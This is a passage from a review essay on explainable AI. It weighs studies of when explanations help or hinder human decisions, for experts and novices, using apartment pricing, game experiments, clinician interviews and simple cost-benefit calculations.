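Explanations can also make people overlook something in plain view. The best evidence for this comes from people who weren't experts. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices, most of them with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and for almost every apartment, everyone with the model saw the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight of the facts and added, for instance, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Comparing them with people who saw the predicted price but not the formula isolates the effect of the explanation.

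The most important test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it did not account for whether that many bathrooms made sense with one bedroom. A careful person should have chosen a much lower price.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People stayed closer to the inflated price (*p* = .003) |
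| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Same effect (*p* < .001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first estimated every price without the model | No significant difference (*p* = .85) |
| 4 | 800 | Two invented apartments, and half the people got a warning about the unusual combination of rooms | Same effect without the warning (*p* < .001 for both), no significant difference with it (*p* = .996 and .10) |

The effects were modest: a rough calculation from the published test statistics gives about 0.2 standard deviations in Experiment 1, and between 0.3 and 0.4 in Experiment 2 and among people without the warning in Experiment 4. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the formula did not significantly change how closely people followed the model, perhaps because the layout was less strange.

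Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload kept people from noticing the odd combination of rooms. This would explain why the formula did no clear harm when people had first priced the apartment themselves or had received a warning. The researchers also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or stated. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before seeing it. Those who saw the two-term formula could guess well, so they might have anchored on a price that was too high. Experiment 4 left out this step and the effect still appeared, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the only cause.

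It would be surprising if a formula with only two terms overloaded people, though. If the amount of information had caused the problem, the eight-term formula should have made the mistake even harder to notice, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this. The longer formula did make estimates for ordinary apartments less accurate, which looks more like overload, but they found this only in an analysis they had not planned.

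Persuasion doesn't explain the result well either, because on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-term formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the prices from the eight-fact model. The formula may instead have directed people's attention. It doesn't mention bedrooms, so someone who checks the price against it has no reason to look at them. This would be a variant of the first cause, in which an explanation draws attention away from part of the case instead of from the whole task.

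An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, so the effect may be smaller for experts. But experts also have to notice when a case is unusual, and an accurate explanation could lead them to check only the factors it mentions.

### Reasons during a live match

The kind of explanation may matter as well as the amount. *Wait, But Why?* (Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues, 2021) starts from earlier research in which people who wanted to understand a computer system mostly asked why it had done something. Yet when professional commentators described live matches of a strategy game, only about 3% of their remarks gave reasons. Either viewers who knew the game didn't need reasons or had no time to take them in, or commentators found reasons too hard to produce live.

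Robertson and colleagues showed 111 players of Dota 2, a fast team game, ten minutes of a professional match. One group saw only the broadcast. The other two also had a map with markers for certain events, which they could click to read a text. One of these groups read brief statements of what had happened, while the other read explanations of why, based on comments from expert players.

Compared with the broadcast-only group, viewers with the "what" texts did better on a quiz about the match, while viewers with the "why" texts reported a higher cognitive load. Robertson and colleagues conclude that informed viewers benefit from explanations but cannot process reasons in real time. Similarly, the slower Minecraft players built faster with a short phrase but not with a diagram.

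The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. The participants only watched, so the study does not show that reasons make anyone play worse, although Ma's survey summarises it as a finding about task performance. The "why" texts were also more detailed than the "what" texts, so the extra load may have come from their length. The texts explained what human players had done, and explanations of an AI might work differently. Still, the study shows that a questionnaire can detect the effort of reading explanations during a fast game, which makes the lack of any measured increase in Minecraft slightly more informative.

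People who know a game well sometimes still need an AI's reasons explained. In *The shoutcasters, the game enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), even very experienced experts had difficulty understanding and judging some of a real AI's unconventional behaviour. An expert in that position may have no time to read an explanation during the match.

### The autonomy depletion theory

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose that explanations can deplete people's autonomy, by which they mean the sense of being in control of a decision. In their account, reading an AI's reasons makes people question their own, which takes working memory. Once the load exceeds their capacity, they feel less in control and eventually stop using the AI.

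They model autonomy *A* as a quantity that drifts up or down at a rate μ and also fluctuates at random. The rate depends on the amount of explanation *I*, on a scale from 0 to 5. With the values they chose,

μ(*I*) = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*²

Autonomy tends to grow when *I* is below about 1.5 and to shrink above that. At *I* = 4, the rate is −0.26. A person gives up when autonomy falls to a boundary *B*, which is lower for people with more working memory. For someone who starts at 1 and has a boundary of 0.5, the expected time until she gives up is

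ln(1 / 0.5) / (0.02 + 0.26) ≈ 2.5

where 0.02 comes from the random fluctuations. One unit of time stands for ten minutes, so the model predicts that she will give up after about 25 minutes of heavy explanation. It also implies that an AI should explain more while people feel in control and less once they are tired.

These predictions have not yet been tested against data from people, though Margondai and Mouloua say that tests of four of them with human participants are under way. They report that simulations confirmed all five, but they generated the simulated users from the same equations, so the agreement can show that they solved the equations correctly but not that people behave this way. They also chose some of the values to reproduce the pattern they wanted to explain, in which a moderate amount of explanation works best.

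Some of the paper's results do not seem to follow from its equations. The paper gives decision quality as 10 × *I* × exp(−0.04*I*²), which is highest when *I* is about 3.5, but reports that quality peaks when *I* is 2. For people with the largest working memory, the equations imply about a 99.7% chance of giving up within 100 minutes of heavy explanation, while the paper's table gives 54%. The simulations may have included something the paper doesn't describe.

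The earlier findings that the theory is meant to explain are also uncertain. Margondai and Mouloua credit Wanner and colleagues (2021) with finding that physicians reached 55% performance with explanations of a model as a whole and 81% to 87% with explanations of single cases. Even if these figures are right, they compare two kinds of explanation and do not show how physicians would have done with advice alone. Margondai and Mouloua also cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) for the claim that too much explanation overwhelms people. Ma describes that study as a test of three ways to make people think harder before relying on an AI, which is a different question. Both claims need checking against the original studies.

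The theory would also need an addition to explain why experts and novices differ, since it has a term for working memory but none for skill. Unlike the other accounts, it holds that the harm builds up during a session. In Overcooked, people with explanations started behind and seemed to catch up, the opposite of what one would expect if explanations wore them down. That trend may be chance, however, and a game score doesn't measure how much in control people feel.

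### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test these causes against each other with a modified version of the house-building task. Each player would first practise alone until her times stopped improving, then build with the same partner in several conditions, in a balanced order. The panel would always have the same size and brightness, and its content would change equally often in every condition except the blank one.

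| Panel | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Blank | How fast the player builds with the partner alone |
| Irrelevant diagram, such as the rules of a partner in a different game | The cost of having something else to look at |
| The partner's rules, which she has already learned | The added cost of matching the panel to what she knows |
| The partner's rules for a new phase of the build, which she has not learned | Whether new information repays these costs |

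If the irrelevant diagram slows experts as much as the familiar rules do, looking away is probably the cause. If the familiar rules slow them more, even when they spend the same time looking at each panel, the extra delay probably comes from matching the rules to what they know.

Players would soon learn to ignore an irrelevant diagram, which would make the comparison unfair. To prevent this, the researchers could ask a question about the panel after every build and pay for correct answers. They would then also need builds without this payment, to see whether experts look at the panel unrewarded.

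Researchers could test whether a message slows players by breaking their rhythm if they showed it either between two layers of the house or halfway through a row of blocks. The message takes equally long to read in both places, so any extra delay mid-row would come from the interruption. They could also have the message spoken, to measure how much of the harm remains when players can keep their eyes on the game.

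Testing whether reasons persuade experts requires advice that is sometimes wrong. The partner could recommend which material to gather next, with or without a reason, and be wrong one time in five. Sometimes the player would choose before hearing the recommendation. If reasons persuade experts, they should abandon more correct choices when a wrong recommendation comes with a reason, even if they decide just as quickly.

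Such an experiment would need many more people than the original 30. If the panel slows experts by 0.3 standard deviations of the differences between one player's builds, an experiment would need about 90 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Showing that experts respond differently from novices would take about 175 people in each group, assuming the panel does not slow novices at all. The browser version of Minecraft that Gu and colleagues built would help with recruiting, although measuring players' gaze precisely would be easier in a laboratory.

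## When a more accurate mental model repays the attention it costs

Even if researchers knew exactly why a panel slows experts down, its designer would still have to decide whether to show it. An explanation that takes attention can be worth having if it prevents enough mistakes, or a few very expensive ones. Compared with showing the AI's output alone, its net gain per case is

(errors prevented − errors caused) × cost of an error − reading time

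The error terms are shares of cases, and the other two terms are in seconds. The errors an explanation causes include wrong answers that a user accepts because the reason given is convincing, and events she misses while reading. The formula leaves out fatigue, and including it would make long explanations look worse. A user makes a similar calculation when she decides whether to read an explanation, but a designer chooses for many users at once and has to count harm to other people, such as patients.

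### One explanation, two kinds of user

This example uses illustrative numbers. Reading the explanation takes 15 seconds, an error adds 600 seconds, and the explanation causes no errors. It prevents a third of a novice's errors but only a fifth of an expert's, because the mistakes that experts still make are harder to catch.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the explanation | 30% of cases | 5% of cases |
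| Errors it prevents | 10% of cases | 1% of cases |
| Time saved per case | 60 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Reading time per case | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Net gain per case | +45 seconds | −9 seconds |

The explanation saves the expert time only if an error wastes more than 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes. If the explanation also misled her in one case out of 200, that threshold would rise to 3,000 seconds. With the numbers in the table, a company would still save time overall by showing everyone the explanation, as long as more than one in six users were novices.

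Published results allow rough estimates of when explanations are worth the extra time for some professionals. For the tutors whom Chen and colleagues studied, written reasons added 4.4 seconds per remark, and accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher. If that gain is real, which is uncertain, the reasons are worthwhile when a wrong judgement is worse than losing about 190 seconds. The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues spent about one more second looking and were right 2.8 percentage points more often. Their threshold is about 36 seconds, and missing a melanoma is far worse than losing that much time.

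### Turning the expert's loss into a gain

A designer can change the result by showing the same explanation less often. Suppose the system flags 10% of cases as doubtful, and these contain half of the errors that the explanation could prevent. If the explanation appears only in flagged cases, the expert saves 3 seconds and spends 1.5 seconds reading, averaged over all cases, for a net gain of 1.5 seconds per case. The novice's gain falls from 45 seconds to 28.5, because for her the explanation was worth reading in the unflagged cases too.

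This depends on how well the system picks the cases. If it flagged a tenth of them at random, the expert would lose 0.9 seconds per case. The expert breaks even only if the flagged tenth contains at least a quarter of the preventable errors. It may contain fewer if the AI is confident when it is wrong.

An expert can also learn from explanations and then stop reading them. Reading 20 of them takes 300 seconds. If she then avoids one error over the next 200 cases, she saves 600 seconds, for a net gain of 300. Reading an explanation in each of those 200 cases would instead result in a net loss of 1,800 seconds. The faster improvement with explanations in Overcooked might be a benefit of this kind, if it was not due to chance.

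What she learns has to stay true long enough to make up for the time she spent learning it. If she avoids one error per 200 cases, she needs 100 cases to recover the 300 seconds. If the company replaces the AI after 50 cases, she has lost 150 seconds and may have to start learning again.

### Failures too rare to show up in the average

Advocates of transparency expect some explanations to pay for themselves on one bad day, and the formula can put numbers on this. Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 cases, and each failure that the operator misses costs 600,000 seconds, or almost seven days of lost production. Without an explanation she catches 30% of these failures, and with one she catches 80%. The explanation is then worth another

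0.0001 × 0.5 × 600,000 = 30 seconds per case

which turns the expert's loss of 9 seconds into a gain of 21.

An ordinary experiment would almost certainly miss this benefit. If 30 experts handled 20 cases each, there would be a 94% chance that the machine never failed. The researchers would correctly find that the explanation slowed experts by 9 seconds per case, but they would have no data on its benefit. If a failure did occur, the single enormous delay would look like an outlier and would not show up in median times.

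When failures are rare, researchers can stage them in a simulator. They measure how often people catch the failures with and without the explanation, and how long people spend reading it in normal cases. They then use the real failure rate to weigh the extra failures caught against the reading time. Detecting a rise from 30% to 80% in the share of failures caught would take only about 15 people in each group. However, people in a two-hour experiment may be more alert than an operator who has not seen a failure for years, and who may have stopped reading the explanation long before she needs it.

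The failure rate is often unknown, especially for a new AI system. If the machine in the example failed once in 100,000 cases, the benefit would shrink to 3 seconds and the expert would lose time again. So the possibility of a rare disaster does not show that a particular panel is worth its reading time. When a failure can kill people, designers also have to make a moral judgement about how much reading time is justified to prevent it.

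### Better knowledge and the same decision

An explanation can give someone a more accurate mental model without preventing any errors. A Minecraft player who learns that her partner never checks the stock of wood benefits only if she would otherwise have run out. If she always keeps plenty of wood, she understands her partner better but builds the house just as she would have without the explanation.

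Decision theorists measure this as the value of information, the amount by which a piece of information improves the result of the best available choice. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for being caught in the rain without one, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and nothing for choosing correctly. Taking the umbrella is therefore best whenever the chance of rain is above one in three.

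Suppose it rains on half of all days. Without a forecast, a person does best by taking the umbrella every day, losing 25 points on average. A forecast that correctly gives a 60% chance of rain on half the days and 40% on the rest makes her beliefs more accurate. But both figures are above one in three, the chance above which she should take the umbrella, so she still takes it every day and the forecast is worth nothing. A sharper forecast of 70% or 30% would let her leave it at home on the days with a 30% chance. Her average loss would fall by 2.5 points to 22.5. If the effort of reading the forecast were equivalent to losing 3 points, she would still be better off without it.

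Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to people who already make decisions with or without an AI. If *D* stands for a person's own decisions, the extra value of a new signal *V* is

*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

where *R* is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how the signals relate to the outcomes. To estimate it, the researchers train one program to predict outcomes from people's past decisions, and another to predict them from those decisions plus the new signal. They then work out the best choice under each set of predictions and compare the payoffs. A value near zero means that the signal is irrelevant or that people already use what it tells them. This could provide a test of the redundancy view, which implies that an explanation should add less to an expert's decisions than to a novice's.

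The researchers also used the method to design explanations. SHAP, a common technique, divides a prediction among the facts that contributed to it. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, shows how those facts affect how much value the AI's prediction adds to human judgement. In an online experiment, AI assistance reduced people's errors more when they saw both kinds of explanation than when they saw only SHAP or no explanation. This suggests that aiming explanations at what people are missing helps, though the participants were crowd workers, not experts.

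The value of information is an upper limit on how much an explanation can help, because people may misinterpret a signal or give it too much or too little weight, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out. The definition also leaves out attention, so designers have to subtract that separately. The limit can still rule out some explanations before anyone tests them. The expert in the first example loses 30 seconds per case to errors, so an explanation that takes her longer than that to read cannot save her time, even if it prevents every error.

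### Fuller explanations and what people learned from them

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much explanations improved people's mental models and how demanding people found the explanations. In 2018, they asked 124 people with no AI background to watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game, which it had learned by trial and error. At each of 14 points in the game, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did.

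One group also saw saliency maps, which show the parts of the game that most influenced the agent. Another saw reward bars, which show the points the agent expected to gain or lose from each option. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

At the end, everyone described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions, with the agent's four basic principles worth 100 points in total. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored higher than those who had seen neither (*p* = .005). The published statistics imply a difference of about 23 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 38), so the improvement was probably substantial.

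It did not clearly help people predict what the agent would do. They made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so they could use only what they had learned earlier. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and people with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but it is weak evidence of harm, because any one of the four groups would come last at three or four of the 14 decisions on average by chance. The reward bars seemed to help at the three decisions that involved an enemy tank, which the agent ignored unless it was the only enemy.

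People who saw the reward bars, with or without the maps, found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only the maps, by about half a standard deviation (*p* = .007). The researchers left the group without explanations out of this comparison, so it does not show how much effort the bars added compared with watching the game without explanations.

The bars may also have drawn attention away from the game. People who saw only the bars mentioned the current state of the game in 9.1 of their 14 predictions on average, compared with 11.6 for people without explanations. Some tried to guess what the next bars would look like and based their predictions on that.

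Experience may have mattered. Among people without explanations, those with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games described the agent better than those with less (*r* = 0.44), but among people with both kinds of explanation, the gamers did slightly worse (*r* = −0.19). The explanations may have taught beginners what the gamers already knew, or they may have hindered the gamers. However, these two groups included only nine non-gamers between them, so a few unusual people could have produced the difference.

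An earlier study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), is more favourable to full explanations. The researchers gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. They varied the explanations' completeness (how much of the system they covered) and soundness (how accurately they described it). They scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements about the system from correct ones.

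Three of the four highest mental model scores came from people who received the most complete and most sound explanations. Most people who received moderately complete and moderately sound explanations scored near the bottom, though the researchers had expected that version to work best. Sound but incomplete explanations also led to poor mental models. People who received them concentrated on a complicated sheet about each song and had more unanswered questions.

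Kulesza and colleagues also compared the benefits people saw in the explanations with the effort they reported. They added two ratings of whether learning about such a system was worth the time, then subtracted ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. People given more complete explanations scored higher on this measure, even though they had more to read. But each group had only four or five members, and one of the benefit questions asked them to imagine that the recommendations would improve. Participants were also listening to music in a session of up to two hours, so reading was much less of a burden for them than it would be for someone building something under time pressure.

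The effort of reading a detailed explanation may depend on how it is presented. In the more recent *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who could reveal the details gradually took in much more information than people who saw summaries, but reported a similar cognitive load. People who got all the details at once did not consistently write better critiques than those who saw summaries. A designer therefore cannot judge the effort from the amount of information alone.

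### A controller that decides how much to show

The value of an explanation can also change from one moment to the next. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a controller that chooses how much to show users based on estimates of their trust and workload. They tested it in an online game where players had to search 15 buildings per mission as quickly as possible.

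For each building, players chose either light armour, which made the search take 3 seconds, or heavy armour, which made it take 7. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and anyone who met them in light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot recommended which armour to wear and was right 70% of the time. At low transparency, players saw only its report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building.

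The controller treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. It infers trust from whether players follow the robot's advice, and workload from how long they take to respond. The researchers used data from 196 people to estimate how the three displays affect these states. The controller updates its estimates as people play and chooses the display with the highest expected reward:

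ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Both rewards are negative numbers of seconds, so the controller minimizes lost time. If the designer sets the weight ζ to 0.5, a second lost through a bad choice counts as much as a second spent choosing, which makes sense if only total time matters. At this setting, the controller never showed the thermal images. At 0.91 and 0.95, a second lost through a bad choice counts about 10 and 19 times as much as a second spent choosing. The controller then showed the images when the player's trust was very likely to be high, to discourage her from simply following the robot.

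The time penalties in the game help explain why the images were rarely worth the time. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so light armour takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour takes only 7. A player who knew this would always wear heavy armour, so the robot's recommendation would not help her. Perfect information would reduce her average from 7 seconds to 5, so the images could save her at most 2 seconds per building. A player who always followed the robot would average 8 seconds and could save up to 3. Real players did not know how reliable the robot was, so some may have gained more from the images than a player who did.

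Akash and colleagues tested the controller in two experiments, with 100 and 97 people. Showing the images every time led to the best decisions, but people responded faster at low and medium transparency. The controller fell between high and low transparency on both measures. It let the designer adjust the tradeoff between speed and accuracy but did not eliminate it.

The method would need changes before it could be used with experts. It has one set of parameters for everyone and no measure of skill or understanding. It treats agreement with the robot as a sign of trust, although an expert may agree because she reached the same conclusion herself. It also treats a slow response as a sign of high workload, even if she is calmly checking the evidence.

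### What nobody has measured in the same people

To apply the net-gain formula to a real system, a designer would need to know the errors prevented and caused, the reading time and the cost of an error, separately for experts and novices. A test of people's mental models would also be necessary to show whether better understanding produced the gain. None of these studies measured all of this together:

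| Study | Mental model | Attention | Results of the work | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleja and colleagues, viewers | Questions during pauses | Not measured | None, people only watched | Not reported separately |
| Paleja and colleagues, builders | Not measured | Workload ratings | Build time | Solo build time |
| Anderson and colleagues | Descriptions and predictions | Workload ratings and time per decision | None, people only watched | Gaming experience |
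| Kulesza and colleagues | Correct and incorrect statements | Workload ratings | Not measured | Not measured |
| Akash and colleagues | Not measured | Response time | Choices of armour, with costs in seconds | Not measured |

The Minecraft result is hard to use without reading times. An expert who took 20 seconds longer with the panel might have read for 20 seconds and gained nothing, or read for 60 seconds and saved 40 by avoiding unnecessary trips. In the second case, a panel that gave the same benefit but took only 30 seconds to read would make her 10 seconds faster than having no panel.

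Paleja and colleagues did not vary the size of the decision tree or how specific the status phrase was. They suggest testing larger and more complex explanations, with training time adjusted to match. If researchers also recorded reading time and tested what people had learned, they could find the point where reading another branch of the tree takes an expert more time than it saves.

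## Whether to explain less or to explain differently

If an explanation panel slows skilled people down, its designer can show less of it or change what it shows and when. People who think guidance is redundant for experts tend to favour showing less. Advocates of transparency reply that someone expert in a task may still lack some information about the machine, and that a good panel would give her only that. A skilled Minecraft player might do best with a panel that stays blank until her AI partner is about to do something she would not expect.

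The two proposals overlap, because a system that explains only one case in ten explains less but still has to pick the right one. Much of the disagreement is about who or what should choose the cases: the designer, the user, a fixed rule, or a program that learns from the user's behaviour.

### A short message before the detail

A designer can show a short status message first and give the detail later. The slower Minecraft players built faster with the status phrase than with the diagram, which supports this order. The published results don't separate the phrase from the diagram for the experts, so it is unclear whether switching to the phrase would have removed their delay.

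Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared short and detailed summaries in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants chose between two options, clicking to reveal information about each one piece at a time. They could type notes into a chat window and ask a language model to summarise them. "Gist" summaries gave the essential difference between the options, while "verbatim" summaries kept the details.

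People chose more accurately and felt more confident with the summaries, especially when it was hard to predict whether more searching would help. Gist summaries seemed to help people combine what they had found more efficiently, while verbatim summaries led them to explore more. Someone building something under time pressure would probably prefer the gist, but someone looking for a hidden flaw might need the details. However, the summaries restated people's own notes, so the experiments did not test explanations of an AI's reasons.

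*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes a system that gives a brief summary when the user's workload is high and more detail when the user trusts it more. The extra detail could give a trusting user a reason to check the AI. The controller that Akash and colleagues built similarly showed thermal images to players who probably trusted the robot. Both approaches depend on good estimates of trust and workload, which are hard to get while someone is working.

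### Explanations on request

If users can ask for an explanation, the system doesn't have to predict when they want one. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024 about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. A senior nurse began to describe an explanation displayed alongside the prediction, then asked, "do you want the explanation?"

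*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that when a system gives people information they did not want, they may ignore the explanations and follow the AI blindly, or ask for so much clarification that it breaks up their attention and disrupts the task. A button for requesting explanations would not prevent either problem. In the student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, most people missed an instruction in an explanation that was already on their screen, so they would have been unlikely to click a button to see it.

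People usually ask an AI to explain its answer because they have doubts. Someone who is confidently wrong, or who has accepted a wrong answer without noticing anything odd, has no reason to ask. Explanations on request therefore save attention most reliably in routine work, but they are a weak safeguard against mistakes that look routine.

### When the Overcooked partner speaks

A fixed rule can determine when an AI gives an explanation, without the user having to ask. Fernandes and Sardinha developed such rules for their cooking game after a pilot with eight graduate students. The game's AI partner chose a subtask ten times a second, and in the pilot it announced every choice. Players could not follow the messages or react to them, and said they concentrated on the game instead. Many of the messages reflected small changes that made no difference to coordination.

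In the final version, the partner sent a message only when one of four triggers occurred:

1. **Blocking:** the player was standing where the partner wanted to go, or one tile from its path. The message might begin "Excuse me, I want to", followed by the subtask.
2. **Critical step:** the partner chose a subtask that was essential for progress, such as adding the last onion to a soup or collecting a finished one. This message began "I'll".
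3. **Distance travelled:** the partner had walked a set number of tiles since its last message. It then announced, "I'm going to", followed by the subtask.
4. **Change of subtask:** the partner switched to a new subtask, and said "Now I'll" do it. The system ignored moments when the partner was briefly undecided.

The triggers had an order of priority, and the system waited at least six seconds after each message before sending another. An 80-second round could therefore contain at most 14 messages, although the partner chose a subtask about 800 times. In the text version, each message stayed on screen for four seconds.

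The pause applied to every trigger, so a partner that had just announced a new subtask could not warn the player two seconds later that she was in its way. The partner could also change its plan many times during the four seconds that a message was visible. None of the triggers depended on what the player already expected. A skilled player who saw her partner carry the last onion towards a pot could guess what would happen next, but the critical-step trigger made the partner announce it anyway.

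In the main experiment, Fernandes and Sardinha compared the filtered messages with no messages, not with a constant stream. The pilot is a good reason to avoid a constant stream, but it can't show that these four triggers are the right ones.

Some players wanted different messages. One suggested that the partner should say "Get out the way" when the player made a mistake, instead of "I'm trying to serve a plate". Another wanted to divide the work. Fernandes and Sardinha conclude that the partner would need to commit to a plan for longer and have a model of the player's actions and goals. In this case, better explanations would require a different AI, since the existing partner had no lasting plan to explain.

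### Explaining only what the user does not expect

Rahman and colleagues suggest that senior clinicians may look at explanations mainly when an AI's output differs from what they expected. *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations for LLM recommendations on very small devices, recommends showing them automatically when the AI may be wrong or the user is surprised or confused. But a badly timed explanation can annoy users more than one they have learned to ignore. The study's participants preferred explanations that were always shown to inefficient adaptive ones, and wanted the AI to be as transparent as possible.

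Following this rule requires knowing what the user expects. The most direct way to find out is to have her answer first, then show an explanation only when the AI's answer differs from hers. This may also make her harder to mislead, since people in the 2026 skin-diagnosis study relied more on the AI when explanations appeared before they had formed their own view. But she has to work through every case herself, so the AI saves her little time.

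Suppose an expert gets 5% of yes-or-no cases wrong and the AI gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree in

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14% of cases

and those cases include nine-tenths of her errors. She would read about one explanation in seven and still get a chance to correct most of her mistakes.

But the same cases may be difficult for both people and AI systems. If the AI makes half of the expert's errors too, they disagree in only 10% of cases, and those include only half of her errors. In the other half, the AI confirms her wrong answer and shows no explanation that might reveal the mistake. The system could reduce this risk by also explaining a random sample of the cases in which they agree, though she would have more to read.

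### Choosing the content for each person

A program can also learn which explanation works for a particular person. Feng and Boyd-Graber tried this in 2022 with a quiz game in which a program chose the explanation for each question and learned from how well people did. They reported that the program improved the performance of both experts and crowd workers.

*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (2023) describes a related method called Ardent. The method treats the choice of explanation as a bandit problem, in which a program tries different options and gradually chooses those that give better results more often. Ardent's only feedback is the user's final decision, so it estimates how strongly each explanation inclines her towards an action. It then ranks the explanations by how strongly they favour the action the system supports.

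This ranking is useful if the supported action is right, but otherwise the program has learned which reason is most likely to persuade this particular expert to make a mistake. The quiz program was designed for the safer goal of improving human performance, but a system can learn to do this only if someone later finds out whether each decision was right. In a hospital, that may take months.

Changing an explanation's content can also make it less persuasive. When Guo and colleagues had people estimate sale prices, ordinary SHAP explanations tended to keep people's estimates closer to the AI's. ILIV-SHAP, the version designed around what the AI's prediction adds to human judgement, did not have this effect. This is some evidence for explaining differently, though the participants were crowd workers.

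*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) warns against assuming that a short list of selected reasons always works. In more complex decisions, such as medical ones, participants were less likely to express preferences about selected information. A doctor may reasonably worry that the system left out a reason she needed.

### Letting people edit the partner

In all these approaches, the user can only respond to what she learns about the machine. In their 2024 Overcooked study, Paleja and colleagues also let some people change how their AI partner behaved. After each round, they saw the partner's decision tree and could edit it with no time limit. They could add or remove questions, change the facts used in the tree, and change the partner's actions or the probability of each action. They could expand the tree to up to 16 endings.

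The study had five groups of ten people, and everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the kitchen where the cooks could work separately or together, people who could edit the tree improved significantly over the four rounds (*p* < .01) and reached higher best scores than people who could only look at it (*p* < .05). In the other kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other, and no group improved significantly.

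The gain in the first kitchen suggests that understanding a partner helps more when people can use that understanding to change the partner. The gain might not hold for everyone, because people who were more familiar with decision trees improved more, and ratings of the editor's usability varied widely. People edited between rounds, so editing time did not count against their scores. A company would have to count that time, but if a worker edits her partner once and then uses it for weeks, the editing time per task could be small.

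Another group played with a partner controlled by a neural network, whose rules nobody could inspect. In the kitchen with the barrier, this group beat all four groups with tree-based partners. In the other kitchen, it did not score significantly higher than the people who edited their partner. But the neural network was already the better player, having averaged 295 points in simulated games in that second kitchen, compared with 171 for the tree, so the comparison does not show that hiding the rules helped. An AI simple enough to explain may be so much worse at the task that its explanations cannot make up the difference.

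### What experts ask for

Experts do not always want less explanation. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, all aged 21 to 30, and watched them analyse data on Titanic passengers. A program predicted who had survived, and SHAP charts explained its predictions. The researchers generally counted people as experts if they scored at least 67% on a test of AI knowledge, though they reclassified a few after interviews.

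The novices went through the charts one by one out of curiosity and tended to treat them as the truth about the data. The experts were more cautious and cared more about efficiency. They formed hypotheses about the data first, used the charts to check them, and skimmed charts that resembled ones they had already read.

Yet the experts preferred the denser charts, including tables that let them compare passengers, and one called the bar charts "too simplistic". Novices liked the bar charts and found the dense ones cluttered. The experts wanted material they could draw their own conclusions from, and many wanted to know how SHAP calculated its values. Giving all experts the short version would have taken away the charts they valued most.

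Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about the data and the program's predictions. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this gap to the novices' closer reading, but the gap is less than one question out of ten. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices'. Nobody worked without the charts, so there is no way to tell from the study whether the charts helped either group.

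The experts' caution was also partly misplaced. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the program, and only two correctly distinguished these from problems with SHAP itself. Their selective reading didn't save them much time, since both groups spent about a third of the session on the charts.

The intensive care clinicians came closer to saying that experts need less explanation. A senior nurse described junior staff as "the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience and get used to a tool. But only two of the 14 clinicians mentioned experience as a reason for needing explanations, while six mentioned how complex the patient's condition or the decision was, so a consultant with an unusual patient may want more explanation than a junior doctor with a routine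 one.

These interviews also can't show whether senior clinicians would work better with fewer explanations. The AI's predictions were correct in both scenarios the clinicians saw, so nobody had to catch a wrong one.

People don't always prefer what helps them. The Minecraft players rated their partner more highly with the diagram, although explanations slowed the experts down. The air traffic controllers disliked a heatmap that seemed to reduce their workload. Researchers can use interviews to find out which explanations experts would read or switch off, but they need to measure experts' performance to learn which ones improve it.

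### Length and detail in language-model assistants

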